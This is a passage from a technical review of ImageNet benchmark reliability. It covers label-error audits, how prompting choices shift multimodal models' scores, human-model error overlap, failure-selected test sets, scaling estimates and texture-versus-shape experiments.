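For ReImageNet, Volkov and colleagues re-examined every validation picture, including those that all the models had got "right". They trained seven annotators and gave them related categories together, such as all the birds. Before labelling, the annotators looked through each category's pictures and wrote a definition to fit them. This was often necessary, as with "tiger cat", whose pictures include striped house cats, small wild cats called oncillas, and tigers.

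The annotators then drew a box around each listed object that a viewer would notice immediately. Their software suggested boxes and showed the 20 labels that an image-text model ranked highest, with example pictures of each. For species, they consulted iNaturalist, a website where experts check the identifications. Volkov and colleagues had expected to settle the rules in advance, but the annotators kept finding cases that the rules didn't cover, so the rules and the category definitions changed. In a second pass, which was still under way at publication, annotators revisit the pictures with the final rules and with suggestions from multimodal language models.

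The 12% of official labels that are wrong fall into three groups. In 2,763 pictures, the annotators found one listed object, and it was not the official one. In another 1,387, they found several listed objects, none of them the official one. In the remaining 1,886, they found no listed object. The annotators also found more than one valid label for 33.3% of the pictures, against 11% to 22% in earlier audits, partly because they began by labelling everything visible, however small. They stopped doing this when it became clear that the number of labels depended on how hard each annotator looked.

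The table gives accuracy on the 48,114 pictures with at least one valid label. The last column covers only the 2,763 pictures where the annotators replaced the official label with a single different one.

| Model | Type | Original labels | Corrected labels | Where one label replaced another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | multimodal | 72.5% | 77.6% | 46.1% |
| Qwen3-VL | multimodal | 71.0% | 77.0% | 45.7% |
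| Gemma 4 | multimodal | 69.5% | 74.9% | 45.9% |
| SigLIP | image-text | 84.9% | 87.9% | 43.7% |
| SigLIP 2 (largest) | image-text | 86.7% | 89.0% | 42.6% |
| EfficientNet-L2 | supervised | 89.8% | 90.5% | 36.3% |
| EVA-02 | supervised | 91.3% | 91.4% | 35.6% |

The multimodal models gained five to six points, while EVA-02 gained almost nothing. This looks hard to reconcile with the 2022 audit, which found that nearly half of a similar model's apparent mistakes were not real.

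### Why the audits disagree

Kisel and colleagues' results from an earlier stage of the relabelling, covering 625 categories, explain most of the puzzle. By the original labels, EVA-02 was wrong on 9.9% of those pictures. The annotators accepted more than half of these answers, or 5.7% of all the pictures. This includes pictures with nothing on the list, where Kisel and colleagues counted any answer as correct. But EVA-02 also lost credit on 5.8% of the pictures, where it had matched an official label that the annotators rejected, so the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. The 2022 panel had looked only at answers marked wrong, so it could find only the gains.

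EVA-02 gave the official label for about 60% of the pictures whose labels the annotators had replaced, compared with 38% for GPT-4o. EVA-02 never trained on these pictures, so it must have learned the mistakes from the training set, whose labels came from the same procedure. A person who had never seen ImageNet's labels would be unlikely to make the same mistakes so often.

A supervised classifier's measured error rate therefore depends on how many official labels the auditors reject. Volkov and colleagues scored the same models on several earlier label sets, including one that Tsipras and colleagues made in 2020 for 10,000 of the pictures. The table leaves out pictures with no label that the auditors accepted.

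| Auditors | Pictures | Official label rejected | EVA-02 errors | GPT-5.4 errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shankar and colleagues | 19,549 | 2.3% | 3.7% | 21.8% |
| Volkov and colleagues | 48,114 | 8.6% | 8.6% | 22.4% |
| Beyer and colleagues | 46,837 | 9.7% | 8.6% | 22.5% |
| Tsipras and colleagues | 9,684 | 15.3% | 15.3% | 26.2% |

EVA-02's error rate varies by a factor of four across the label sets, while GPT-5.4's changes much less. The choice of pictures doesn't explain EVA-02's variation, because its error rate by ReImageNet's labels is between 8.6% and 9.0% on all of these subsets. Vasudevan and colleagues built on the label set in the first row, which is the most favourable to supervised classifiers, so the error rate of about 2% they report for ViT-3B is probably too low.

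ReImageNet's 8.6% figure comes from the most thorough procedure, but it depends heavily on the annotators having been right. About two thirds of the errors it attributes to EVA-02 are on pictures where the annotators overruled the official label. On pictures where they kept the label, EVA-02 was wrong only about 3% of the time.

Multilabel scoring has the opposite effect because it is lenient. If a picture shows a desk, a mouse and a keyboard, any of the three counts as correct, even if the mouse is barely visible. EVA-02 named an accepted object in 91.1% of multilabel pictures, but named the largest one in only 58.8%. Volkov and colleagues also looked at 323 multilabel pictures in which all the immediately noticeable objects belong to a single category. Under a stricter rule that accepted only that category, EVA-02 scored 74.3%, GPT-5.4 79.6% and Gemma 4 82.0%. With so few pictures, gaps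 of about five points could be due to chance, but EVA-02 clearly no longer has its large lead.

EVA-02 scored 92.3% on pictures with six or more valid labels, only slightly above its 91.5% on pictures with one, even though more answers count as correct on the crowded pictures. Volkov and colleagues attribute the small difference to the many small objects that crowded scenes tend to contain.

### How the question changes the score

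For multimodal language models, the test procedure can matter more than the labels. Kisel and colleagues tested GPT-4o in several ways on the same 625 pictures, one per category. When it had four options, three of them random, it chose the official label 99.6% of the time. This fell to 90.7% with easily confused options and to 74.7% with all 1,000 categories.

By the corrected labels, about 9% of the answers behind the 99.6% score were wrong. If the official label is wrong and the other options are absurd, the official label is still the most sensible choice, so the test rewards the model for a wrong answer.

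Smaller details of the procedure had large effects too:

- **Grouping.** Researchers often send several pictures in one request to save money. When all ten came from the same category, GPT-4o's accuracy on the original labels rose from 75.8% to 86.0%, and Qwen3-VL's from 63.5% to 77.0%, because the models tended to repeat one label for the whole group.
- **Number of pictures.** LLaVA-OneVision scored 42.6% with one picture per request and 27.2% with ten. GPT-4o was hardly affected.
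- **Names or numbers.** Qwen3-VL scored 64.2% when it answered with a category's name and 48.0% when it answered with the category's number on the list.

Kisel and colleagues also found that GPT-4o gave an answer outside the list for 5.3% of all pictures. The rate was 16.4% for pictures that contain nothing on the list, where such an answer may well be accurate.

Volkov and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, Gemma 4 and Qwen3-VL only with free answers. On the corrected labels for the 625 categories, GPT-4o scored 77.6% with free answers and 82.4% when it was given the full category list and its stray answers were matched to that list. If GPT-5.4 gained as much from a list, its score would rise from 77.6% to about 82%, still behind SigLIP 2 and EVA-02. This is only a rough guess, because the effect of a list varies between models, and Qwen3-VL did better without one.

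### People on the same pictures

Shankar and colleagues also measured how well people do. Five of the researchers trained on ImageNet pictures for two months and wrote a guide to the hardest distinctions. Each then labelled 1,000 ImageNet pictures, one per category, and 1,000 from the newer test set. They could consult the guide and 100 example pictures of every category, and they had no time limit. They typically spent 26 seconds on a picture, but sometimes up to 40 minutes. Their accuracy on the ImageNet pictures, with any correct label accepted, ranged from 91.9% to 97.3%. Someone who didn't know the thousand categories would do much worse.

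In 2020, the best human labeller beat the best model, which scored 95.5%. Two years later, Vasudevan and colleagues used their updated labels to compare the same person with their two models.

| | All categories | Organisms | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-3B | 97.8% | 97.4% | 98.1% |
| Greedy Soups | 98.6% | 98.4% | 98.8% |
| Best human labeller | 97.4% | 95.4% | 99.0% |

The models had overtaken the human labeller on organisms by two to three points. The labeller was still ahead on objects, but with 590 object categories, the lead over Greedy Soups amounts to about one picture. The comparison may also favour the models slightly, because the panel had rechecked the models' wrong answers but not the labeller's.

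People and models mostly failed on different pictures. Of the 2,000 pictures in the 2020 experiment, all five people got the same 10 wrong, nine of dogs and one of a monkey. All 72 models got the same 27 wrong, including 19 of objects such as a cup and a nail. Only two pictures, both of dogs, were in both groups. If the two sets of failures were unrelated, the expected overlap would be about 0.1 pictures, so some pictures are hard for both people and models, but not many.

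Researchers usually measure this overlap with error consistency, written κ. It compares how often two observers are both right or both wrong with how often that would happen by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose a person and a model are each right on 90% of pictures. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be right on 81% and both wrong on 1%, so they would agree on 82%. If they actually agree on 90%, κ is 0.08 ÷ 0.18, or 0.44, and half of the model's mistakes are on pictures the person also gets wrong. A κ of 1 means they fail on exactly the same pictures, and 0 means the overlap is no greater than chance.

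The measure works poorly for very accurate models because κ with people necessarily approaches 0 as a model's accuracy approaches 100%, as *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) explains. A low κ on ordinary ImageNet pictures would therefore mean little, and harder pictures give more informative measurements. On the distorted pictures of *LAION-C* (2025), κ between models and people ranged from 0.15 to 0.45. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026), which also used distorted pictures, people's mistakes overlapped more with other people's mistakes than with almost any model's.

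*HumanVQA* (2026) found a similar gap on questions about pictures. The model that agreed most with the majority of participants reached a κ of about 0.4, while a single participant compared with the rest reached 0.63. Models and people partly agree on which pictures are hard, but someone checking a model's work should expect mistakes that a person would not make.

### Mistakes that annotators and models share

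An audit can't catch a mistake that the auditors make too, and the early audits could have missed many mistakes this way. Beyer and colleagues never checked the 25,111 pictures on which the models agreed with the official label, and Vasudevan and colleagues acknowledge that they would have missed any wrong label that the models repeated. ReImageNet's annotators looked at every picture, but they saw a model's suggestions beside it, and Volkov and colleagues warn that the suggestions may have influenced them.

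Kisel and colleagues tested how reliable the annotators' corrections were. They went back to the pictures where the annotators had overruled the official label and showed the annotators four candidate answers in random order, with their sources hidden. The four included GPT-4o's answer and the annotators' own earlier choice. When that earlier choice was a single label and GPT-4o had disagreed with it, the annotators now discarded it completely in 50.6% of cases.

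GPT-4o's measured accuracy on the overruled single-label pictures rose from 34% to 55% as a result. Some of that rise may have come from annotators deferring to a plausible suggestion. But the multimodal models had gained six points or more from the corrected labels before this second look, so that gain doesn't depend on it.

Non-expert annotators may also confuse the same species that a model does. Kisel and colleagues used labels from an expert, who had rejected about 30% of the official ones, for 159 pictures from four weasel-family categories. EVA-02 scored higher than the largest SigLIP 2 model on the official labels (73.6% to 67.9%), but SigLIP 2 scored higher on the expert's labels (91.8% to 80.5%).

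A label may be wrong even when different kinds of models agree on it. Volkov and colleagues chose GPT-5.4 and SigLIP 2 because the two tend to make mistakes on different pictures, then selected the pictures that both models labeled the same way. The annotators rejected 4.7% of those shared labels, so in each of these cases either both models were wrong or the annotators were. The disagreement was greater on newer test sets derived from ImageNet, which suggests that those contain even more label errors.

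For some pictures, nobody can check the label. Two ImageNet photographs show people with white cream on their skin. The annotators labelled one "sunscreen" because the woman was on a beach in a bikini, so a model that relied on the beach alone would have been marked correct. In the other, they took the cream for body paint because of the stripes on the face and what looked like a festival in the background. Volkov and colleagues admit that either label could fit both pictures.

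## New and deliberately hard test sets, and the effect of scale

An audit corrects the labels on old pictures, but it cannot show how well a classifier handles new ones. By 2019, researchers had spent years choosing models by their scores on the same 50,000 ImageNet photographs, so the scores might partly reflect tuning to those photographs. New test sets can check this, and there are two kinds. A replication gathers new pictures without regard to any model's answers, while a failure-selected set keeps only pictures that a chosen model got wrong. Accuracy on a replication estimates accuracy on other pictures gathered the same way. Accuracy on a failure-selected set depends on which model was used to select the pictures and how strict the selection was, so researchers cannot convert it into an error rate for ordinary photographs.

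### Fresh pictures

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set, ImageNetV2, by following ImageNet's original method as closely as they could. They took pictures from about the same period as the originals from Flickr, a photo-sharing site that ImageNet's organisers had also used. They gave crowd workers the original instructions and kept ten pictures for each of the 1,000 categories. Models typically scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on ImageNetV2 than on the original test set. The best model of the time, PNASNet, fell from 82.9% to 72.2%.

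Chance could not explain the drop, because with 10,000 pictures it shifts a score by only about one point. Tuning to the old test set was a better suspect. But in that case the newest models, which came out of the most tuning, should have lost the most, and they lost slightly less. The ranking of the models hardly changed, and their scores lay close to a straight line:

accuracy on ImageNetV2 = 1.11 × accuracy on ImageNet − 20.2 points

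A slope above 1 means each extra point of accuracy on the old pictures came with slightly more than a point on the new ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were a little harder. When they built a test set from only the easiest candidates, those crowd workers had accepted most readily, the drop in accuracy almost disappeared.

The new pictures were harder even though the researchers had tried to match the difficulty using selection frequency, the share of workers who accept a picture as an example of its category. If 40% of ImageNet's goldfish pictures had a frequency between 0.6 and 0.8, then four of the ten new goldfish pictures did too. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) found that this matching was flawed because each frequency came from only about ten workers. It therefore depended partly on chance, which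 affects ImageNet's pictures and the new ones differently.

Suppose 90% of the Flickr candidates have a true acceptance rate of 60%, meaning that 60% of all workers would accept them, and the other 10% have a true rate of 90%. ImageNet's pictures had already passed a filter, so suppose their proportions are reversed. A picture that 8 of 10 workers accept has a measured rate of 80% in either dataset. But the average true rate of such pictures is 65% for Flickr and 88% for ImageNet, because a Flickr picture with eight votes is usually one with a true rate of 60% that got more votes than expected by chance.

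Engstrom and colleagues showed each picture to 40 workers and found average selection frequencies of 85.2% for ImageNet and 80.7% for ImageNetV2. After they corrected for the bias, only 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the original 11.7-point drop remained. Most of the apparent failure to generalise came from a slightly harder choice of pictures.

The second replication deliberately changed how the pictures were taken. Web photographs mostly show a chair upright and in a room, so a classifier can use the room as a clue. *ObjectNet* (Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, 2019) had crowd workers photograph objects in their own homes, with random instructions about how to turn the object, where to put it and where to stand. The set has 50,000 pictures in 313 categories, 113 of which overlap with ImageNet's. On the shared categories, leading models from AlexNet (2012) to PNASNet (2018) scored 40 to 45 points lower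 than on ImageNet, although most of the objects were centred and unobstructed. The researchers also forbade training on the pictures and gave each one a red border one pixel wide so that others can find copies in a training set.

Unusual angles account for only part of that gap. *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) reports that accuracy rose by about 10–15% when the models received only the object, cut out of its surroundings. Accuracy for bananas rose from 27% to 70%, but the models still did much worse overall than on ImageNet. In *ImageNet-Hard*, Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) observed that zooming in on the middle of the picture helps far more on ObjectNet than on ImageNet, and they attribute this to the long, narrow format of phone pictures. A model can therefore improve on ObjectNet by learning to ignore the edges, without getting better at recognising objects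 from unusual angles.

### Pictures that a model got wrong

Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, introduced ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 unaltered photographs. They limited it to 200 ImageNet categories where a mistake would be egregious, such as mislabeling a Persian cat as a candle. For the dragonfly category, they downloaded 81,413 photographs from iNaturalist. They deleted a photograph if either of two ResNet-50 networks classified it correctly in any of ten crops or gave the correct label a confidence above 0.15, which left 8,925. In a second round, they capped each confusion at 15 pictures to keep the mistakes varied, which left 1,452. They then picked 80 clear ones by hand.

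Models that had played no part in selecting the pictures also did badly on them. DenseNet-121, which has a different design, scored about 2%, although ordinary classifiers usually get at least 90% on normal pictures of these categories. Hendrycks and colleagues put human accuracy at around 90%. The classifiers' labels for various pictures of a swimming alligator included "cliff", "lynx" and "fox squirrel". These shared failures show that the networks had weaknesses in common, but not how often they mislabel an ordinary dragonfly picture, since the filter had already removed 89% of the downloads.

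ImageNet-Hard is a stricter version of the same idea. Taesiri and colleagues suspected that many mistakes come from poor framing, so they resized each picture to 36 sizes and took nine crops at each size. Across all 324 crops, even AlexNet got at least one right answer for 90% of ImageNet's pictures, though random guessing would have reached 32%. They then searched seven test sets for pictures that CLIP got wrong in every crop. Three rounds of checking cut the collection from 13,925 pictures to 10,980. It includes many sketches and some artificially fogged or otherwise degraded pictures, so it does not test only natural images. The best classifier they tried, EfficientNet-L2, scored 39.0%, against 88.4% on ImageNet.

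The table shows these first results beside more recent ones. For the first three sets, the recent scores are the best among the image-text models that *MoE-ViE* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared. For the last set, the recent score is the best among the 103 public classifiers that *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) tested.

| Test set | Basis of selection | Early result | Best score in 2026 |
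|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | ImageNet's procedure, repeated | 72.2% | 80.2% |
| ObjectNet | random poses, backgrounds and viewpoints | 40–45 points below ImageNet | 88.2% |
| ImageNet-A | two ResNet-50s failed | about 2% | 93.2% |
| ImageNet-Hard | CLIP failed in all 324 crops | 39.0% | 42.2% |

ImageNet-A went from nearly impossible to nearly solved, while the best score on ImageNet-Hard rose by only three points in three years. This may be because ImageNet-Hard's pictures are harder, but there is also a less flattering explanation.

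### How failure selection collects wrong labels

A filter that keeps the pictures where a model's answer differs from the label will collect mislabeled pictures as well as hard ones. Guo calls such a filter a failure screen and the pictures it keeps survivors. To count the mislabeled survivors, he ran failure screens on ImageNet's validation pictures, using the ReImageNet annotations as the correct answers.

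All 66 supervised classifiers in his main group failed on 1,892 of the 50,000 pictures. The annotators had reached a decision on 1,833 of these, and 61% had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of all pictures. By Beyer and colleagues' older relabelling, the figure is 69%. The reason follows from a simple identity:

share of survivors with a wrong label = share of all labels that are wrong × share of wrongly labelled pictures that survive ÷ share of all pictures that survive

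About 20.7% of the wrongly labelled pictures survive the 66 classifiers, compared with 3.75% of all pictures. By the identity, the share of surviving pictures that are wrongly labelled is 0.111 × 0.207 ÷ 0.0375 = 0.61. Any one of the 66 models can remove a correctly labelled picture by recognising the object, so only 1.6% of those pictures survive. A model removes a wrongly labelled picture only if it repeats the mistake. Supervised classifiers repeat many of ImageNet's mistakes, which keeps the share of wrongly labelled pictures that survive down to about a fifth.

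Stricter screens make the problem worse:

| Screen | Pictures that survive | Wrong labels among survivors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 11.1% |
| One ResNet-50 fails | 23.5% | 28% |
| At least 50 of the 66 fail | 11.5% | 42% |
| All 66 fail | 3.8% | 61% |

Each time the number of survivors halves, the share of wrong labels grows by a factor of about 1.3 to 1.5. Guo fitted a curve to this pattern and tested it on screens made from two other groups of models, 22 image-text models and 14 classifiers pretrained on very large collections. The predictions were off by 2.4 points on average. On ImageNetV2, the curve predicted 46% wrong labels among the pictures that all 66 classifiers miss, but a separate human relabelling found 67%.

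A further 26% of the 1,833 pictures are correctly labelled but poorly suited to a benchmark, because they show several listed objects and a model may have named a different one. Only 204 (11%) have a correct label and a single listed object that no model could name.

Many of ImageNet-Hard's labels are wrong, as the identity predicts. About half of its pictures come from ImageNet, and Guo matched 5,646 of them to the originals. Of the 5,464 with a decided annotation, 32% have no correct label among the answers that the benchmark accepts. Taesiri and colleagues had estimated 14.7% for the whole set after their cleaning. Nobody has relabelled the sketches, ObjectNet pictures and pictures from other sources, so one volunteer checked 200 of them without seeing any model's answers. The volunteer could judge 143 and rejected the labels of 41% of those. This is weak evidence, especially for ObjectNet,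 where the volunteer may have rejected a label only because the object was unrecognisable.

Wrong labels explain only part of the low scores. Accepting corrected answers alongside the original ones raises the best model's score on ImageNet-Hard from 42.2% to 55.5%, but this scoring is lenient because the old wrong answers still count. On the ImageNet pictures in the set that do contain a listed object, accepting only the corrected answers raises the best model's score from 64.3% to just 65.3%, so it is still wrong on about a third of them. The model gained credit for a quarter of the answers originally marked wrong, but lost credit where it had matched a wrong label.

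ImageNet-A shows no such build-up of wrong labels. The same volunteer rejected 10% of the 140 ImageNet-A labels that could be judged, with a margin of error from 5% to 16%, which is no higher than ImageNet's 11.1%. When Guo repeated the set's automatic filter on ImageNet's pictures, 24% of those that passed had wrong labels, far below the 60% that his curve predicted. The filter lets models choose among only 200 categories, which removes many easy mistakes, so fewer pictures pass, but correctly and wrongly labelled ones drop out at about the same rate. ImageNet-A's builders then chose the final pictures by hand, which probably removed most of the remaining wrong labels. Selecting pictures that models get wrong is therefore defensible if people carefully check the ones that pass the filter.

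Test sets inherit label problems even when they aren't filtered for pictures that models get wrong. Volkov and colleagues distinguish sets that reuse ImageNet's pictures and labels from sets that put new pictures into ImageNet's categories. The second kind still inherits the categories' overlapping definitions and misleading names. In the human relabelling that Guo used, people rejected 11.9% of ImageNetV2's labels. Volkov and colleagues estimate that at least 5.8% of ImageNet-A's labels are wrong, based on pictures for which two strong models agree on a different label. The best model's error rate on ImageNet-A is 6.8%, so the set can hardly measure further progress.

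To find out whether some pictures are hard even when correctly labelled, Guo took the 5,735 ImageNet pictures that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers get wrong. He tested 36 other models on them. Their average accuracy was 22%, and nearly half of their errors were on pictures with wrong labels. He then kept only the 444 pictures that both relabellings confirm as showing the labelled object and no other. The 36 models averaged 44% on these, compared with 79% on the whole validation set, and the best model reached 70% on the 444 pictures.

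These 444 pictures, 0.9% of the validation set, are good evidence that most classifiers still mislabel some clear-cut photographs. The true share of hard pictures may be larger, because the check discards every picture that has several listed objects or on which the two relabellings differ. On ImageNetV2, a similar procedure with one relabelling left 265 of 10,000 pictures, and the models averaged 45% on them.

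### What better models have gained

AlexNet was wrong on 43.5% of ImageNet's validation pictures in 2012. By the same official labels, EVA-02 is wrong on about 10%. Kisel and colleagues measured 9.9% on 625 of the categories, while Volkov and colleagues reported 8.7% after leaving out pictures that show nothing on ImageNet's list of categories. The error rate has therefore halved a little more than twice in 14 years. The first halving, to ResNet-152's 21.7%, took about four years.

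The later part of this record is hard to interpret because about 12% of the official labels are wrong. A classifier that recognised everything perfectly but had not learned ImageNet's labelling habits would therefore have a higher measured error rate than EVA-02. Guo found that wrong labels account for 18% of AlexNet's mistakes, but 42% of the mistakes of the most accurate supervised classifier in his main group, so further drops in measured error are weaker evidence of better recognition as models improve.

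New pictures give a clearer view of progress, so the table adds error rates on ImageNetV2. The last model, MoE-ViE-H, has a higher ImageNet error rate than EVA-02 because it is an image-text model that learned from captions.

| Model | Year | ImageNet error | ImageNetV2 error | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 43.5% | 56.0% | 12.5 |
| VGG-19 | 2014 | 25.8% | 38.1% | 12.3 |
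| ResNet-152 | 2016 | 21.7% | 33.0% | 11.3 |
| PNASNet | 2018 | 17.1% | 27.8% | 10.7 |
| MoE-ViE-H | 2026 | 14.9% | 20.0% | 5.1 |

The difference shrank slowly until 2018 and has halved since. MoE-ViE-H scored 80% on ImageNetV2, compared with about 74% expected from the straight line that fitted the older models, so more than ImageNet accuracy has improved.

Model size may affect how often classifiers are wrong. The table gives error rates for three sizes of PE-core, a family of image-text models that Zhang and colleagues used for comparison.

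| Parameters | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 billion | 21.6% | 28.3% | 28.1% | 37.6% |
| 0.3 billion | 16.5% | 22.1% | 15.3% | 11.0% |
| 1.9 billion | 14.6% | 19.8% | 11.8% | 7.4% |

The larger models made fewer mistakes on every test set, and improved most on the two sets with unusual pictures. The gains shrank quickly. Tripling the size cut the ImageNet-A error by 27 points, but the next sixfold increase cut it by less than four. The larger models also received sharper pictures, so size was not the only difference.

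Zhang and colleagues trained their own models on 12.8 billion image-text samples each. Going from 0.1 to 0.3 billion parameters lowered the error on ImageNet from 32.5% to 20.3%, and on ImageNet-A from 72.2% to 27.6%. The larger network also divided each picture into smaller patches, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size either, but it does rule out more data as the reason for the improvement.

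In the early experiments on ImageNet-A, scale had helped much less. A ResNet-50 trained from scratch scored 2.2%, and ResNet-152, which is three times as deep, scored 6.1%. Training the ResNet-50 first on about 14 million labelled pictures, ten times as many, raised its score to 11.4%. Training techniques such as pasting parts of one picture into another gave 7.3% at best. A redesigned network, Res2Net, reached 22.4% without extra data, so Hendrycks and colleagues judged better architectures more promising than more data.

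CLIP then overtook all of these results. In the tests by Taesiri and colleagues, it had practically the same ImageNet accuracy as two supervised classifiers but did far better on unusual pictures:

| Model | ImageNet | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.8% | 36.2% | 0.2% |
| ViT-B/32 | 75.8% | 30.9% | 9.6% |
| CLIP | 75.0% | 66.3% | 71.3% |

ResNet-50's ImageNet-A score is unfairly low because the test set was built from pictures that ResNet-50 models misclassified, but this problem doesn't apply to ViT-B/32 or to ObjectNet. The comparison cannot show that CLIP's advantage comes from learning from language, as researchers often claim, because CLIP also learned from 400 million pictures and is a larger network than the other two. Equal ImageNet scores may not mean equal skill either, since CLIP was not trained on ImageNet's labelling conventions.

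The order reverses on ImageNet-Hard, where EfficientNet-L2 got 39.0% and none of 68 openly released CLIP-style models reached 16%. This time the pictures were selected using a CLIP model's failures, which makes the set a poor basis for comparing CLIP-style models with other kinds. Guo compared the scores of 22 image-text models with what their ImageNet accuracy would predict for a supervised classifier. They scored 3.7 points below the prediction with the original answers and 2.1 points above it with the corrected ones. On the half of the set where people made the corrections, they remained below the prediction, but the gap shrank from 12.5 points to 8.4.

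### Rare categories and the cost of the next halving

The remaining mistakes are spread over many pairs of categories, so to correct them a model has to learn more about many things, some of which people seldom photograph. This difficulty is harder to see in ImageNet because its training set has about 1,300 pictures per category. The web may have millions of pictures of a common animal and a few dozen of a rare one.

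Udandarao and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, compared how often concepts appear in the training data of image-text models with how well the models recognise them. Each equal gain in accuracy required multiplying the number of pictures by the same factor. For example, if each tenfold increase added 10 points, a category with 100 training pictures and 50% accuracy would need 1,000 pictures to reach 60% and 100,000 to reach 80%. As this trend would suggest, accuracy was clearly lower for concepts that never appeared in the training data.

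The evidence is correlational, and frequency may not be the only cause. Rare species, for instance, may also be harder to tell apart than common household objects. But earlier work points in the same direction. Barbu and colleagues cite evidence that performance grows only logarithmically with dataset size.

Later results show that a better architecture, among other things, can shift this relation but not eliminate it. MoE-ViE splits parts of its network into many small "experts" and uses only a few of them for each patch of a picture, which adds capacity with little extra computation. With the same amount of training data, this raised ImageNet accuracy from 67.5% to 72.9% for the small model, but only from 79.7% to 80.7% for the larger one.

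Another way to get more examples of rare categories is to collect pictures selectively. A category that appears once in ten million web pictures has about 40 examples in a set of 400 million. Making the set ten times as large would add 360 examples, along with 3.6 billion pictures of mostly familiar things. For *IronViT*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) started with 85.5 million pictures, removed poor and near-identical ones, and drew 40 million using quotas that limited common subjects. For a later training stage, they searched other collections for 1.5 million pictures from poorly covered areas. Their model is competitive with leading ones after training on fewer than 100 million pictures. However, it learned by imitating existing models that had been trained on other data, so its success doesn't refute the exponential trend.

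For the error rate as a whole, a common assumption is a power law, in which every doubling of the data cuts the error by the same percentage. Suppose a model that has trained on 400 million pictures is wrong on 20% of test pictures, and that for N training pictures

error = 20% × (N ÷ 400 million)^(−0.2)

Halving the error requires multiplying N by 2^(1 ÷ 0.2) = 2^5 = 32, which brings it to 12.8 billion pictures. The exponent of 0.2 is an assumption. With 0.3 the factor would be about 10, and with 0.1 it would be 1,024.

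The formula also assumes that enough data could remove every error. If wrong labels and ambiguous pictures account for 3 of the 20 points, only the other 17 can shrink. To reach a 10% error rate, those 17 points must fall to 7, which takes (17 ÷ 7)^5, or about 84, times the data.

| Target error | Pictures needed if all error can shrink | Pictures needed if 3 points cannot |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 400 million | 400 million |
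| 10% | 12.8 billion | 34 billion |
| 5% | 410 billion | 18 trillion |

All these figures are for adding more pictures of the same mix. Adding pictures from the categories that a model gets wrong could achieve the same reduction with far fewer pictures, if somebody can find them and label them correctly.

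## Experiments that alter one thing in the picture

Test-set accuracy measures how often a classifier is wrong, but not why. ObjectNet's photographs, for example, differ from ImageNet's in pose, viewpoint, background and format, so the lower scores on them could have several causes. An experiment can separate these causes by changing only one feature of a picture. If the classifier's answer changes, it depended on that feature.

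If the label stays the same after a feature is altered, the classifier may still use that feature, because the other features may be enough without it. Changing one thing also tends to change others. For example, pasting in an object can leave a sharp edge around it. Even when nothing else changes, a wrong label shows only that the classifier can make that mistake, not how often it does so on ordinary photographs.

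### Surface against shape

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues made pictures in which an object's surface and outline match different categories. They used style transfer, an algorithm that repaints one picture with the surface of another, to produce 1,280 images such as a cat with elephant skin. The source pictures came from 16 everyday categories, and all four networks in the experiment had classified each of them correctly. A network that called the repainted cat an elephant had therefore recognised the same cat before it was repainted. People saw each image for 0.3 seconds and then picked one of the 16 categories.

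The researchers measured how often an answer followed the outline:

shape share = answers matching the shape ÷ answers matching either the shape or the texture

The share was 96% for people, 43% for AlexNet, 31% for GoogLeNet, 22% for ResNet-50 and 17% for VGG-16. These percentages leave out answers that matched neither category. Geirhos and colleagues note that many of the images were hard for both people and networks. ResNet-50 labelled one image of a cat with elephant skin "Indian elephant" with a confidence of 0.64, and its next two labels were a lemur and a black swan.

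ResNet-50's preference for texture came largely from its training pictures. Geirhos and colleagues repainted the whole ImageNet training set in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, which made texture useless as a clue. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures had a shape share of 81%. It was also more robust to almost every kind of image distortion they tried, except blur. But its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures was 60.2%, compared with 76.1% after normal training, so ignoring texture loses useful information. Training on both sets and then briefly on ordinary pictures alone brought accuracy to 76.7%.

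A network can do well on ordinary ImageNet pictures without learning much about shapes. A modified ResNet-50 that could see only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to contain most outlines, had the official label among its top five answers for 70% of the pictures. The same design did so for 10% of the repainted pictures.

It is debatable whether "elephant" is the wrong label for a cat with elephant skin, since no such animal exists and participants were told that there was no right or wrong answer. The experiment therefore measures a preference for texture or shape, which helps predict which look-alikes a classifier will mislabel. A fur costume should mislead a classifier that relies on texture more easily than a bronze bear would, and the reverse should be true for a classifier that relies on shape.

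The four networks date from 2012 to 2015. Changing only the training pictures raised ResNet-50's score from 22% to 81%, so its original score is a poor guide to how models trained on hundreds of millions of captioned images would perform.

### The setting

Cows usually stand on grass, so a classifier can use the grass to recognise them. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018) gives examples in which a recognition system correctly labels cows on an Alpine pasture but misses or mislabels cows on a beach. The photographs show different cows, so the background may not be the only cause of the errors.

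The paper's main test used pictures from twenty camera traps, which photograph passing wildlife automatically. Systems trained at a few locations did poorly at new ones, and classifiers did especially poorly. Each camera stays fixed, so all pictures from one location share a background that a network can learn along with the animals. However, a new location also brings new lighting. *WildIng* (2026), which still uses these pictures as a test, lists other difficulties, such as darkness, motion blur, vegetation in front of the animal and animals very close to the lens.

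ReImageNet allows a more direct test because its annotators drew a box around each labelled object. Volkov and colleagues gave the models the contents of each box as a separate picture. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost compared with whole pictures.

| Model | Accuracy on whole pictures | Loss: every object cropped | Loss: largest object cropped | Loss: expanded crops |
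|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | 91.4% | 33.5 | 10.8 | 13.6 |
| EfficientNet-L2 | 90.5% | 31.4 | 11.0 | 13.3 |
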